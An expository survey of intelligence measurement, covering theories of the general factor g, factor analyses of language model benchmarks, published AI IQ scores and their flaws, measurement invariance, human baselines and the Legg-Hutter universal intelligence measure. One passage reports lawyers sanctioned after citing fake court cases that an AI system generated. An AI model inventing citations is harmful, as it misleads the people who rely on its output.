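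Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 500 of them. Two tests will have about 250 elements in common by chance. If the strength of each element has a variance of 1, each test score has a variance of 500. The scores vary together only because of the 250 shared elements, so their correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. In general, with N elements, if one test uses a fraction p and the other a fraction q,

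r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

Two tests that use fractions p and q of the elements correlate at √(pq), so a test that uses 80 per cent of the elements correlates at 0.4 with one that uses 20 per cent. Five tests that each use half of the elements correlate with one another at about 0.5, and the first component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance even though no general ability exists. Spearman's pattern also appears, because each correlation is the product of two loadings, √p and √q.

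*Measuring mental capacity* (2013) concludes that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different accounts of the brain. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) agrees that correlations cannot separate them and tentatively suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead. If only a general factor mattered, a single number would determine a person's expected scores on all tests, whereas if there are more elements than tests, the expected scores can form any combination. Noise in real scores would make this difference harder to detect.

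Thomson called the general factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson's model is purely illustrative and amounts to Spearman's ideas from another starting point. He notes that Thomson never claimed it described how the mind physically works. The reply is partly convincing, because the total strength of all 1,000 elements in a person would predict their score on a new test much as a general ability would. But the models predict different effects from an intervention. A drug that improved a single general capacity would raise every score, whereas a drug that improved one element in a thousand would barely change any of them.

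In a third account, abilities start out independent and become correlated because they help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), call this mutualism and model it with equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. Each ability grows towards its own limit, which depends on genes and environment, but every other ability raises the level at which growth stops.

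Take two abilities, and suppose that each adds a quarter of its own level to the other. Their final levels, A and B, satisfy

A = K₁ + 0.25B and B = K₂ + 0.25A

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels that each would reach without help. A child with K₁ = K₂ = 10 ends up at 13.3 on both. A child with K₁ = 14 and K₂ = 10 ends up at 17.6 on the first and 14.4 on the second. The second child began with no advantage in the second ability but gained one from the first. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and equally variable across children, the final abilities correlate at 0.47, about the human average.

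If mutualism is right, correlations should be weak in very young children and strengthen as abilities interact. Gignac tested this in 2014 and found the general factor about as strong in small children as in adults, which counts against the model. Other studies followed adolescents over time and found that those with better vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and that those with better reasoning later gained more in vocabulary. The model predicts such mutual gains, but they don't show that mutualism produces the whole positive manifold.

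Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because they use some of the same processes. But where Thomson treated the overlap as random, they think executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, contribute to many kinds of test, while verbal and spatial processes contribute mainly to their own kind. A weak executive process is also a bottleneck. Suppose solving a verbal puzzle requires an executive step and a verbal step. Someone who gets each right 90 per cent of the time solves 81 per cent of the puzzles. If their success at the executive step falls to 30 per cent, they solve only 27 per cent, and even perfect verbal skills would raise that only to 30 per cent. The same weakness also lowers their scores on spatial puzzles that need the executive step.

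The bottleneck helps explain why fluid reasoning tests, which make heavy demands on executive processes, are often the best single indicators of g. It also helps explain why correlations between tests tend to be higher among people with low IQs, because executive processes would limit their performance more often. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson objected that the theory supports g more than it opposes it. If nearly every test needs the same few executive processes, those processes begin to look like the general ability they were supposed to replace. Kovacs and Conway would answer that these are several processes, and that g results from their overlap and does not cause performance.

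### Gould and Gardner

Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist, made the best-known attack on g in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He accused psychologists of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a physical thing. He argued that calculating a general factor doesn't show that the factor measures anything in the brain.

Gould also argued that the general factor depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. One can draw each test as an arrow, with the angle between two arrows representing the correlation between the tests. Tests that correlate at 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, and unrelated tests are at right angles. When all the tests correlate positively, the arrows form a bundle pointing in roughly the same direction, and Spearman's general factor is an axis through the middle of it. Thurstone rotated the axes until one passed near the verbal tests, another near the spatial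 tests, and so on. His axes described the scores equally well without a general factor.

Carroll and other defenders of g replied that rotation moves the axes but doesn't change the correlations between tests. If axes at right angles replace the general factor, the verbal axis still has to account for some of the variation in spatial scores. If each axis instead passes through the middle of a cluster of tests, the axes are less than 90 degrees apart, so the abilities correlate and a general factor reappears at the next level. Thurstone later accepted this kind of second-order general factor.

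The reply answers the argument from rotation but not Gould's charge of reification, because Thomson's model shows that the same correlations can occur without a general ability. But the charge applies only to people who treat g as a thing in the head. An employer who uses test scores to predict job performance needs the correlations to be real, whether or not a general ability exists.

Howard Gardner, an American psychologist, objected in 1983 that there are several intelligences and that IQ tests cover only a few of them. He originally listed linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligence, plus an understanding of other people and of oneself, and later added skill with the natural world. He relied less on test scores than on cases in which one person's abilities differ sharply. A stroke can destroy a person's speech but leave their musical ability intact, and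 some people with severe intellectual disabilities draw or calculate exceptionally well.

Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. The tests of linguistic, logical, spatial and naturalistic ability and of understanding other people all had substantial loadings on a general factor. The loadings were lower for the other abilities, especially bodily skill. Gardner has long complained that conventional tests turn every intelligence into a verbal or logical exercise, which could inflate the correlations between them. Even so, his intelligences overlap much more than his theory suggests, at least for the abilities most widely accepted as intelligence.

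### Differences between people

Gardner's stroke patients show that speech and music depend on separate parts of a person's brain. This is compatible with the positive manifold, which describes differences between people. Those who are better than others at one task tend to be better at other tasks too. Similarly, arm length and leg length correlate across people, and factor analysis of body measurements produces a general factor of size, although no organ corresponds to that factor.

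Factor analysis uses only differences between people. If everyone had equally good memory, memory would have no variance and would correlate with nothing, although nobody could take a test without it. A capacity can therefore be essential to every mind and contribute nothing to the general factor. A general factor that accounts for half of the variance in scores doesn't produce half of each person's performance. Nor does it imply that practising arithmetic will make a person better at defining words. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes an old division in psychology between research on the general mechanisms of cognition and research on individual differences, and argues for models that connect them.

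The correlations also depend on the population tested. People who are good at arithmetic tend to have larger vocabularies. If researchers added a few thousand pocket calculators to the sample, each with perfect arithmetic and no vocabulary, the correlation would fall or even turn negative. Researchers therefore cannot infer from human data whether a machine that excels at one task will be good at others. They have to test many machines to find out.

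### General factors across language models

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded benchmark results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. Many of the models were slight variations on one another, so the researchers cut the sample to 591. They selected 12 tests, covering school mathematics, law, medicine, history and common sense. All the correlations between tests were positive, and the average was 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, well above the usual human figure.

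Several features of the study help explain why this factor was so strong. Some of the tests had more than a thousand questions, and a language model can answer them all without getting tired, so there was very little random error. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, leaving out spatial ability, short-term memory and speed. Three tests of knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost a single test. But the narrow range probably doesn't fully explain the strong factor, since even the verbal subtests of Wechsler's human tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

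The strength of a general factor doesn't measure how capable the models are. Gignac and a colleague had earlier proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for positively correlated performance at any level of ability, so even a group of weak models could show it. Ilić and Gignac used the more cautious name "artificial general ability" and left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training. The two are hard to tell apart because intelligence requires success on new problems, and a model trained on much of the internet may have seen similar ones.

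The lower levels of the human hierarchy did not appear in the language models' results. Ilić and Gignac had assigned their tests to four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. A statistical model with these four groups did not give a sensible solution, and only a combined group for reading and knowledge emerged beside the general factor. Better tests might separate more of the abilities. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends CHC theory as a starting point for testing language models because it keeps words such as "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning. He accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in machines. That uncertainty also affects AI scores built on CHC theory. Any index that combines benchmarks, such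 as the Epoch Capabilities Index, depends on benchmark scores rising together to some extent.

### What makes the models' scores correlate

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models that seven developers released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. For 19 models he had complete results on five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

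Much of this reflects progress over time, since later models are better than early ones at everything. A sample of children aged 6 to 16 would show an inflated general factor for the same reason. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. After he subtracted the straight-line trend from each set of scores, the remaining differences still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average. The first component then accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variance, which matches the formula for five equally correlated tests.

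Shared training data are harder to remove. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has absorbed more of this text should do better on history, law and medicine, even if it has no general skill that applies to all three. This would be close to Thomson's explanation, with pieces of learned material in place of his bonds.

Laboratories also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and a laboratory that prepares a model for all of them can raise all its scores together. Nothing quite like this happens when psychologists test a sample of the public, although a school that coached its pupils for every subtest would have a similar effect. Krakauer lists both problems, and subtracting the trend over time does not solve either of them.

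Another possible explanation is model size, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, and the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between them, which fell to 0.48 when he controlled for size. He argues that the general factor in earlier studies partly reflected model size.

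Kearns also built a statistical model in which size affects a language model's abilities. It produced two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance, whereas a standard factor analysis had produced one dominant factor with 72 per cent. But it also rescaled the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve along which they tend to rise. When he rescaled the scores but left size out, he got almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so this result is weak evidence about size.

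Controlling for size or date can also remove too much. If larger models are better at reasoning in general, size is a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation, and subtracting its effect would hide the ability researchers want to measure. A study could separate the possibilities better by training models of the same size on deliberately different material and checking whether their scores still rose together.

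### Whether models are becoming less general

Krakauer's title refers to a change over time. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each on the core benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
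| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the peak to every laboratory training larger models in much the same way, and the fall to laboratories starting to specialise. Some produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, and others concentrated on programming or tool use.

The last figure is very weak evidence. With four models there can be at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that he cannot test this period statistically. Across all five core benchmarks together, the fall looks smaller, from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, each based on seven models. These shares imply average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. A single correlation of 0.71 across seven cases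 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.1 to 0.95, so the difference could be due to chance. Krakauer showed that the first component was larger than chance would produce in both of these periods, but not that it had shrunk.

Saturation could also lower the correlations. Once most models score above 90 per cent on a benchmark, their ranking depends on small errors. This is the same range restriction as in the research on IQ and job performance. New models could be as general as older ones but look less general on benchmarks that have become too easy.

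As further evidence of specialisation, Krakauer reports that when he removed the first component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that improvement in one area comes at the expense of another, but removing the first component produces negative correlations even without such a trade-off. Once the common part of the scores is gone, a model that scores above its own average on one benchmark has to score below it elsewhere. For five equally correlated tests, every remaining correlation would be exactly −0.25.

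Some pairs of tests were exceptions to this negative pattern. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59 after the removal, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. These pairs suggest that language models, like people, have groups of related abilities below the general factor. The groups differ from those found in people, and 19 models are too few to map them.

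## What happens when AI systems take tests made for people

Headlines that report an IQ of 136 or 145 for an AI system usually rely on TrackingAI, a website where Maxim Lott publishes the results of tests on language models. The best known of these tests is the online *IQ Test* from Mensa Norway, a branch of the society for people with high IQs. It has 35 visual puzzles and a time limit of 25 minutes. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and the test-taker chooses the missing shape from six options. Every puzzle counts equally, and there is no penalty for wrong answers.

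Mensa Norway's online test gives no IQ below 85 or above 145. Even for people, it is only a rough guide. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* suggests using it as practice for the society's authorised, supervised test.

### The published scores

OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, got 25 of the 35 puzzles right, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. In April 2025 a later model, o3, reached an IQ score of 136, which about 1 person in 120 would match. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* describes this figure as a rolling average over seven runs. By April 2026, xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro shared first place at 145.

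A tie at the maximum would normally mean that the test could not measure either model any higher. But TrackingAI has also published scores outside the range of Mensa Norway's test. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a score of 150 in early April 2026. Other models score in the 70s, although the lowest possible result on the test is 85. TrackingAI must therefore convert correct answers to IQ in its own way, and CryptoSlate doesn't explain how a model could exceed the maximum.

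Small differences between the leaders mean little. Mensa Norway's scale spreads 60 IQ points over 35 puzzles, so each correct answer adds about two points on average. The four-point gap between the joint leaders and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could come from two puzzles.

The engineer and investor Ryan Shea created the website AI IQ, which assigns IQ scores to AI models without giving them an IQ test. According to VentureBeat (2026), the site groups 12 existing benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning. It uses a curve for each benchmark to convert a model's result into an IQ, then averages the scores for the four groups. In mid-May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with about 136, followed by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 132.

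AI IQ calibrates its curves by hand rather than against a norm sample, and it doesn't publish the exact conversions. It also caps scores at a low level on benchmarks it considers easy or likely to have leaked, and lowers a model's score when results are missing. These precautions are sensible, but they make the final number depend heavily on one site's judgement. A score of 136 does not mean that the model outperformed 99 per cent of a group of people who took the same 12 benchmarks.

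The choice of test can change an AI system's IQ score more than several years of progress do. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* lists an IQ of 152 for the original GPT-4. It also lists a verbal IQ of 155 for ChatGPT, which the psychologist Eka Roivainen obtained with an older Wechsler test. AI IQ puts GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, near 75.

### Words and pictures

TrackingAI gives the Mensa puzzles in two forms. Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains that models able to process images receive the original pictures, while other models receive a description in words. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask up to ten times and scores the latest answer. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) gives the April 2026 results, which include eight models with a score for each form:

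| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Six of the eight AI systems did better when the puzzles were described in words than when they were shown as pictures. Whoever describes a puzzle has to decide which features to mention, such as the number of dots or the direction of an arrow, and noticing those features is part of solving it. Claude 4.6 Opus would rank above 97 per cent of people on the verbal version and below 88 per cent of them on the picture version. The picture scores are more comparable to human scores because people take the test with pictures.

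GPT-5.4 Pro scored 73 on the test in words and 145 on the test in pictures. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports a score of 130 on a different set of questions for what appears to be the same model, although the article changes the version number from one sentence to the next. The 73 is therefore hard to believe as a measure of reasoning. A fault in how the test ran, such as refusals or misread answers, seems a more likely cause than a real drop in ability.

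### Leaked questions

The internet text that language models learn from may include the test questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that has seen the answer can get the question right without solving it. Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept them off the internet to check for this.

Models usually score lower on the unpublished questions. CryptoSlate reports that o3 scored 116 on them, 20 points below its public score. Parsers VC's *Next-Gen AI* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 141 on the public test and 127 on the unpublished one. Contamination could produce this gap, but CryptoSlate also describes the unpublished test as harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give both tests to the same people. If people also scored 14 points lower on the unpublished test, its difficulty would be enough to explain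 the drop for GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro. Still, o1 kept its lead over other models on the unpublished questions, so memorised answers do not explain its whole advantage.

Once a test leaks, it can also become partly a test of who remembers the questions. The blogger Cremieux cites a study in which students took a medical school admissions exam twice. Their first scores correlated with intelligence but not with memory, and predicted their grades over the next three years. Their second scores correlated less with intelligence and more with memory, and no longer predicted grades.

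Even when the exact questions are kept secret, training can still inflate a model's score, because the model may have seen thousands of similar puzzles and learned the few rules that their designers reuse. People can practise too, but IQ test norms assume that most people haven't practised much.

### Subtests that are trivial for a computer

Some parts of an IQ test are informative only because of human limits. In a digit-span test, the examiner reads out a list of digits and the person repeats it. Most adults start to fail at around seven or eight digits. A language model has the whole list in its context and only has to copy it. Speed tests, such as matching as many symbols as possible in two minutes, are also easy for an ordinary program.

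Including subtests such as digit span and speed can raise a machine's total a lot. A machine that gets the usual maximum scaled score of 19 on those two and the human average of 10 on five others has a total of 88, compared with 70 for the average person. If the subtests correlate at 0.5 in people, 88 is about 1.1 standard deviations above the human mean, which gives an IQ of 117. The machine would seem above average, although its reasoning and vocabulary were exactly average and a simple program could have earned the two high scores.

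Leaving these subtests out creates another problem, because the score would no longer be the IQ that the published norms define. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring response speed separately. They note that it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking, but still matters in practice, for instance in a self-driving car.

In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, ChatGPT got the maximum score on a Wechsler subtest of general information. Among people with similar schooling, those who learn easily tend to know more facts, so their scores are some evidence of how easily they learn. A model trained on much of the internet could get the same score even if it learned very inefficiently.

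### Measurement invariance

Contamination and trivial subtests both make the same score mean different things for people and machines, a problem psychologists call a lack of measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this central to their argument that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare giving a language model an IQ test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't indicate death.

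They start from a standard model of how a person's ability affects the score on question i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the ability, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the score on question i depends on that ability, αᵢ is the expected score of someone with ξ = 0, and εᵢ is random error. Suppose the average person has ξ = 0 and a question has α = 0.5 and λ = 0.2. An average person gets it right half the time, and someone one standard deviation above average gets it right 70 per cent of the time. If every language model has memorised the answer, then for machines α = 1 and λ = 0, so they all get the question right whatever their ability.

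A test is invariant if the distribution of scores at each level of ability is the same in both groups:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Once we know a test-taker's ability y, knowing the group g (human or machine) should not change the scores we expect. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only the loadings λ to match. A question could then be easier for machines but still distinguish strong from weak test-takers equally well in both groups.

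Similar average scores don't show that a test measures the same thing in AI systems and people. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with personality questionnaires, where people rate statements from 1 to 5. Half of the statements might describe an outgoing person and half a shy one, with the scoring reversed for the second half. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the first half and 2 on the second, for an average of 3. Human averages in one large sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would appear to have an ordinary human personality even though it gave the same answer to every statement.

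The blogger Cremieux tried to test invariance on puzzles of the kind TrackingAI uses. He took 26 pattern questions that a human sample had already answered, put them into words, and gave them to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, fifty times. A statistical model with a single general factor fitted the human answers very well. Cremieux could not fit the same statistical model to Claude's answers and compare the loadings, because Claude gave nearly the same answers every time, leaving almost no variation to analyse.

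Cremieux then compared which questions were hard for people and for Claude. Human groups with different amounts of training all tended to find the same questions difficult, but Claude's results had almost no relationship to theirs. This may have been because Claude had read descriptions while the people had seen pictures. To check this, Cremieux gave the questions to 36 volunteers on Discord. Their results matched those of the other people and correlated at −0.08 with Claude's.

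This evidence is suggestive but weak. With only 26 questions, a correlation of −0.08 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.45 to 0.32, so a modest positive relationship is possible. Claude 3 Opus is also far behind current models, and the evidence on errors that Romero and colleagues cite supports the opposite conclusion. The failed factor analysis shows only that the experiment could not test invariance, because fifty runs of one model are more like one person taking a test fifty times than like fifty people taking it once.

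### Which machines would form a norm sample

Researchers can try to fix this by testing many different models, as Ilić and Gignac did with 591, but Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has defined the population such a sample should represent. A psychologist who wants norms for English-speaking adults knows who belongs to that group and roughly how many of them are old, female or university-educated. The public leaderboard on Hugging Face lists about 4,500 models, but many are near-copies and some were built only for programming. Newer models might also replace most of a balanced sample before a researcher had finished collecting it.

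Researchers disagree about what counts as one test-taker. A model can answer as a cautious lawyer or a bored teenager when instructed to, so some researchers treat each persona as a separate individual. Others treat the model as one individual, or treat its varying answers as a population. A language model also has no age, so it can't be matched to an age-based norm group.

Some comparisons don't need a norm sample of machines. If a machine solves more puzzles than 90 per cent of people under the same conditions, its human percentile is 90. The missing sample matters when someone treats that percentile as a measure of intelligence, because nobody knows whether the puzzles measure the same thing in machines as in people, or whether a high score predicts the same achievements.

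### The case for using human tests anyway

People can use a test without claiming that it measures a hidden trait. A company that needs software to solve visual puzzles can benefit from knowing that a model solves 30 out of 35 new ones, whether or not the model reasons like a human. Human tests also come with decades of results from people, which a new benchmark lacks. According to PsyPost, cognitive tests can also examine abstract reasoning, whereas many academic benchmarks mainly reward recall of facts.

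Tests can also rank models even when the exact scores are unreliable. Sühr and colleagues describe how other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this use of benchmarks, but add that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, so a lead over people on one task may not carry over to another.

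When an AI system passes a test made for people, people may assume it has skills the test didn't check. An exam for lawyers can leave out many skills because people who pass usually have them. For example, it doesn't need to check whether a candidate would invent a court case. Sühr and colleagues describe three American lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. Exam results may not have influenced those lawyers, but they could not have learned from a model's bar exam result that it might invent cases.

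Human tests are therefore more useful for tracking whether models improve at a kind of puzzle than for assigning them a human equivalent. For tracking improvement, the number of unpublished questions a model answers correctly would be more informative than an IQ score.

### What a human baseline consists of

Many AI benchmarks have no published norms, so researchers have to test people themselves to get a human baseline. That baseline depends on several choices. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. On some tasks, a person with a calculator and a search engine does much better than the same person with a pencil.

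A percentile based on a small group of people is imprecise. If a machine outperforms half of all people, it could easily outperform anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent of a random sample of 20. With 1,000 people, the range would be about 47 to 53 per cent. Even a large sample can mislead if it consists of students or puzzle enthusiasts.

Pay and time affect how hard people try. Someone who earns a fixed sum per questionnaire gains by hurrying, while a bonus for each correct answer rewards care. A person who gives up after two minutes might have solved the problem in ten. A machine therefore looks better when compared with hurried, unmotivated people than with people who had a reason to persist.

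The human score on a test also depends on how the results are summarised. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the average test-taker solved 60 per cent of the tasks they tried, but every task was solved by at least two people. "Human performance" can therefore mean 60 or 100 per cent, and a machine that scored 80 per cent would do better than the average test-taker but worse than the group as a whole.

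The 100 per cent figure also depends on how many people try each task. Suppose everyone has a 60 per cent chance on every task, independently of the others. With three people per task, at least two will succeed on 65 per cent of tasks. With five people this rises to 91 per cent, and with ten to 99.8 per cent, with no change in anyone's ability. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the figure would rise more slowly, but adding people can only raise it. Designers can also guarantee 100 per cent by discarding every task that fewer than two people solve.

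Machines' scores have the same ambiguity. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer simple questions correctly across repeated attempts and slight changes of wording (Levytam, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, 2026). Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), citing the news site The Decoder, reports that the best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 models was right every time. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds treats the model like the ARC-AGI-2 panel. Counting it only if every attempt succeeds is a stricter test than most people take. People also slip on easy questions, so a fair comparison would count their slips in the same way.

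### What the machine may remember

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, puts test-takers in a game-like environment without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that human testers solve essentially all the environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on one version of the test in September 2026 and 62.7 per cent on another.

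The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra lost its internal reasoning after each move in the standard harness, whereas a custom harness let it keep that reasoning, much as a person remembers what they have just tried. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in the 99.9 per cent result, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

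ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The custom harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because it lets a model keep its reasoning between moves, as human testers can. But critics objected that it is unavailable to rival developers and inflates the result. ARC Prize also warned that even a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence, because its environments are closed and follow fixed rules.

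Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system that users receive, including its tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and the parts may be impossible to separate. They acknowledge that this approach awkwardly implies that the same model becomes more intelligent when it gets better software around it, which is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

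### A profile across ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a framework that profiles AI systems across ten faculties instead of giving them a single IQ. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

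Researchers would test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and independent auditors. They would vary the format, because a system might do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write the answer. They would then give the same tasks to people and report the system's percentile for each faculty, with a margin of error that allows for leaked questions, poorly designed tasks and answers that change from one run to the next.

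This is still a plan, and Burnell and colleagues plot profiles only for three hypothetical systems. They report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They expect a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties to struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all of them would probably do well in many settings.

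Most people would not meet that second standard, even though it is set at the median. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If they correlated at 0.5, about as strongly as human mental tests do, 1 person in 11 would be. A system could therefore score below the median on one faculty and still have a more even profile than most people.

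The faculties come from research on human minds, so the problem of measurement invariance remains. A task that isolates attention in people may depend on something else in a machine. Burnell and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring what a system accomplishes rather than how. They also expect that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have faculties that people lack.

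Sühr and colleagues propose looking for those machine-specific traits directly, using experiments that are impossible with people. A researcher can give an identical copy of a model the same question with the answers in a different order, whereas a person retaking the question would already have seen it. Researchers can also give several models the same extra training before a test so that they start with similar knowledge.

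## Whether intelligence can be a single quantity

An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it can't serve as a common scale for people, animals and machines. A measure that gave every possible mind a single number would have to be based on something other than human test results. The most ambitious attempt, the Legg-Hutter score, is based on the theory of computation.

### Universal intelligence

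In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one. They proposed that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned this definition into a formula.

An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to actions with observations and a numerical reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. The same description would fit a person, a dog or a program.

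The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1, so that an environment can't count for more just because its rewards are larger. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a typical string of a trillion random digits has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about 1 in a million.

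Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. IQ tests rely on the same principle. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. We prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

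An agent that acts at random gets a very low score on this measure, and so does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even if chess could be described in only 100 bits, perfect play would add less than one part in 10^30 to Deep Blue's score. A crude learning program that remembers which actions brought rewards, and usually repeats them, would score higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

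No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate the exact score of any real agent. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) accept that the definition is unsuitable for testing agents directly and work with an approximation.

It is also unclear where people would rank on this scale. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for signals from human senses. They say some learning algorithms might have more universal intelligence than people do.

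Another objection is that the weights make the simplest problems count very heavily. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points this out and adds that a very intelligent agent might do worse than a less intelligent one on some problems, so success on easy problems may be a poor guide to success on hard ones.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine and argue that the choice hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. If the translation program takes 100 bits, the change is trivial for a string with a complexity of a billion bits.

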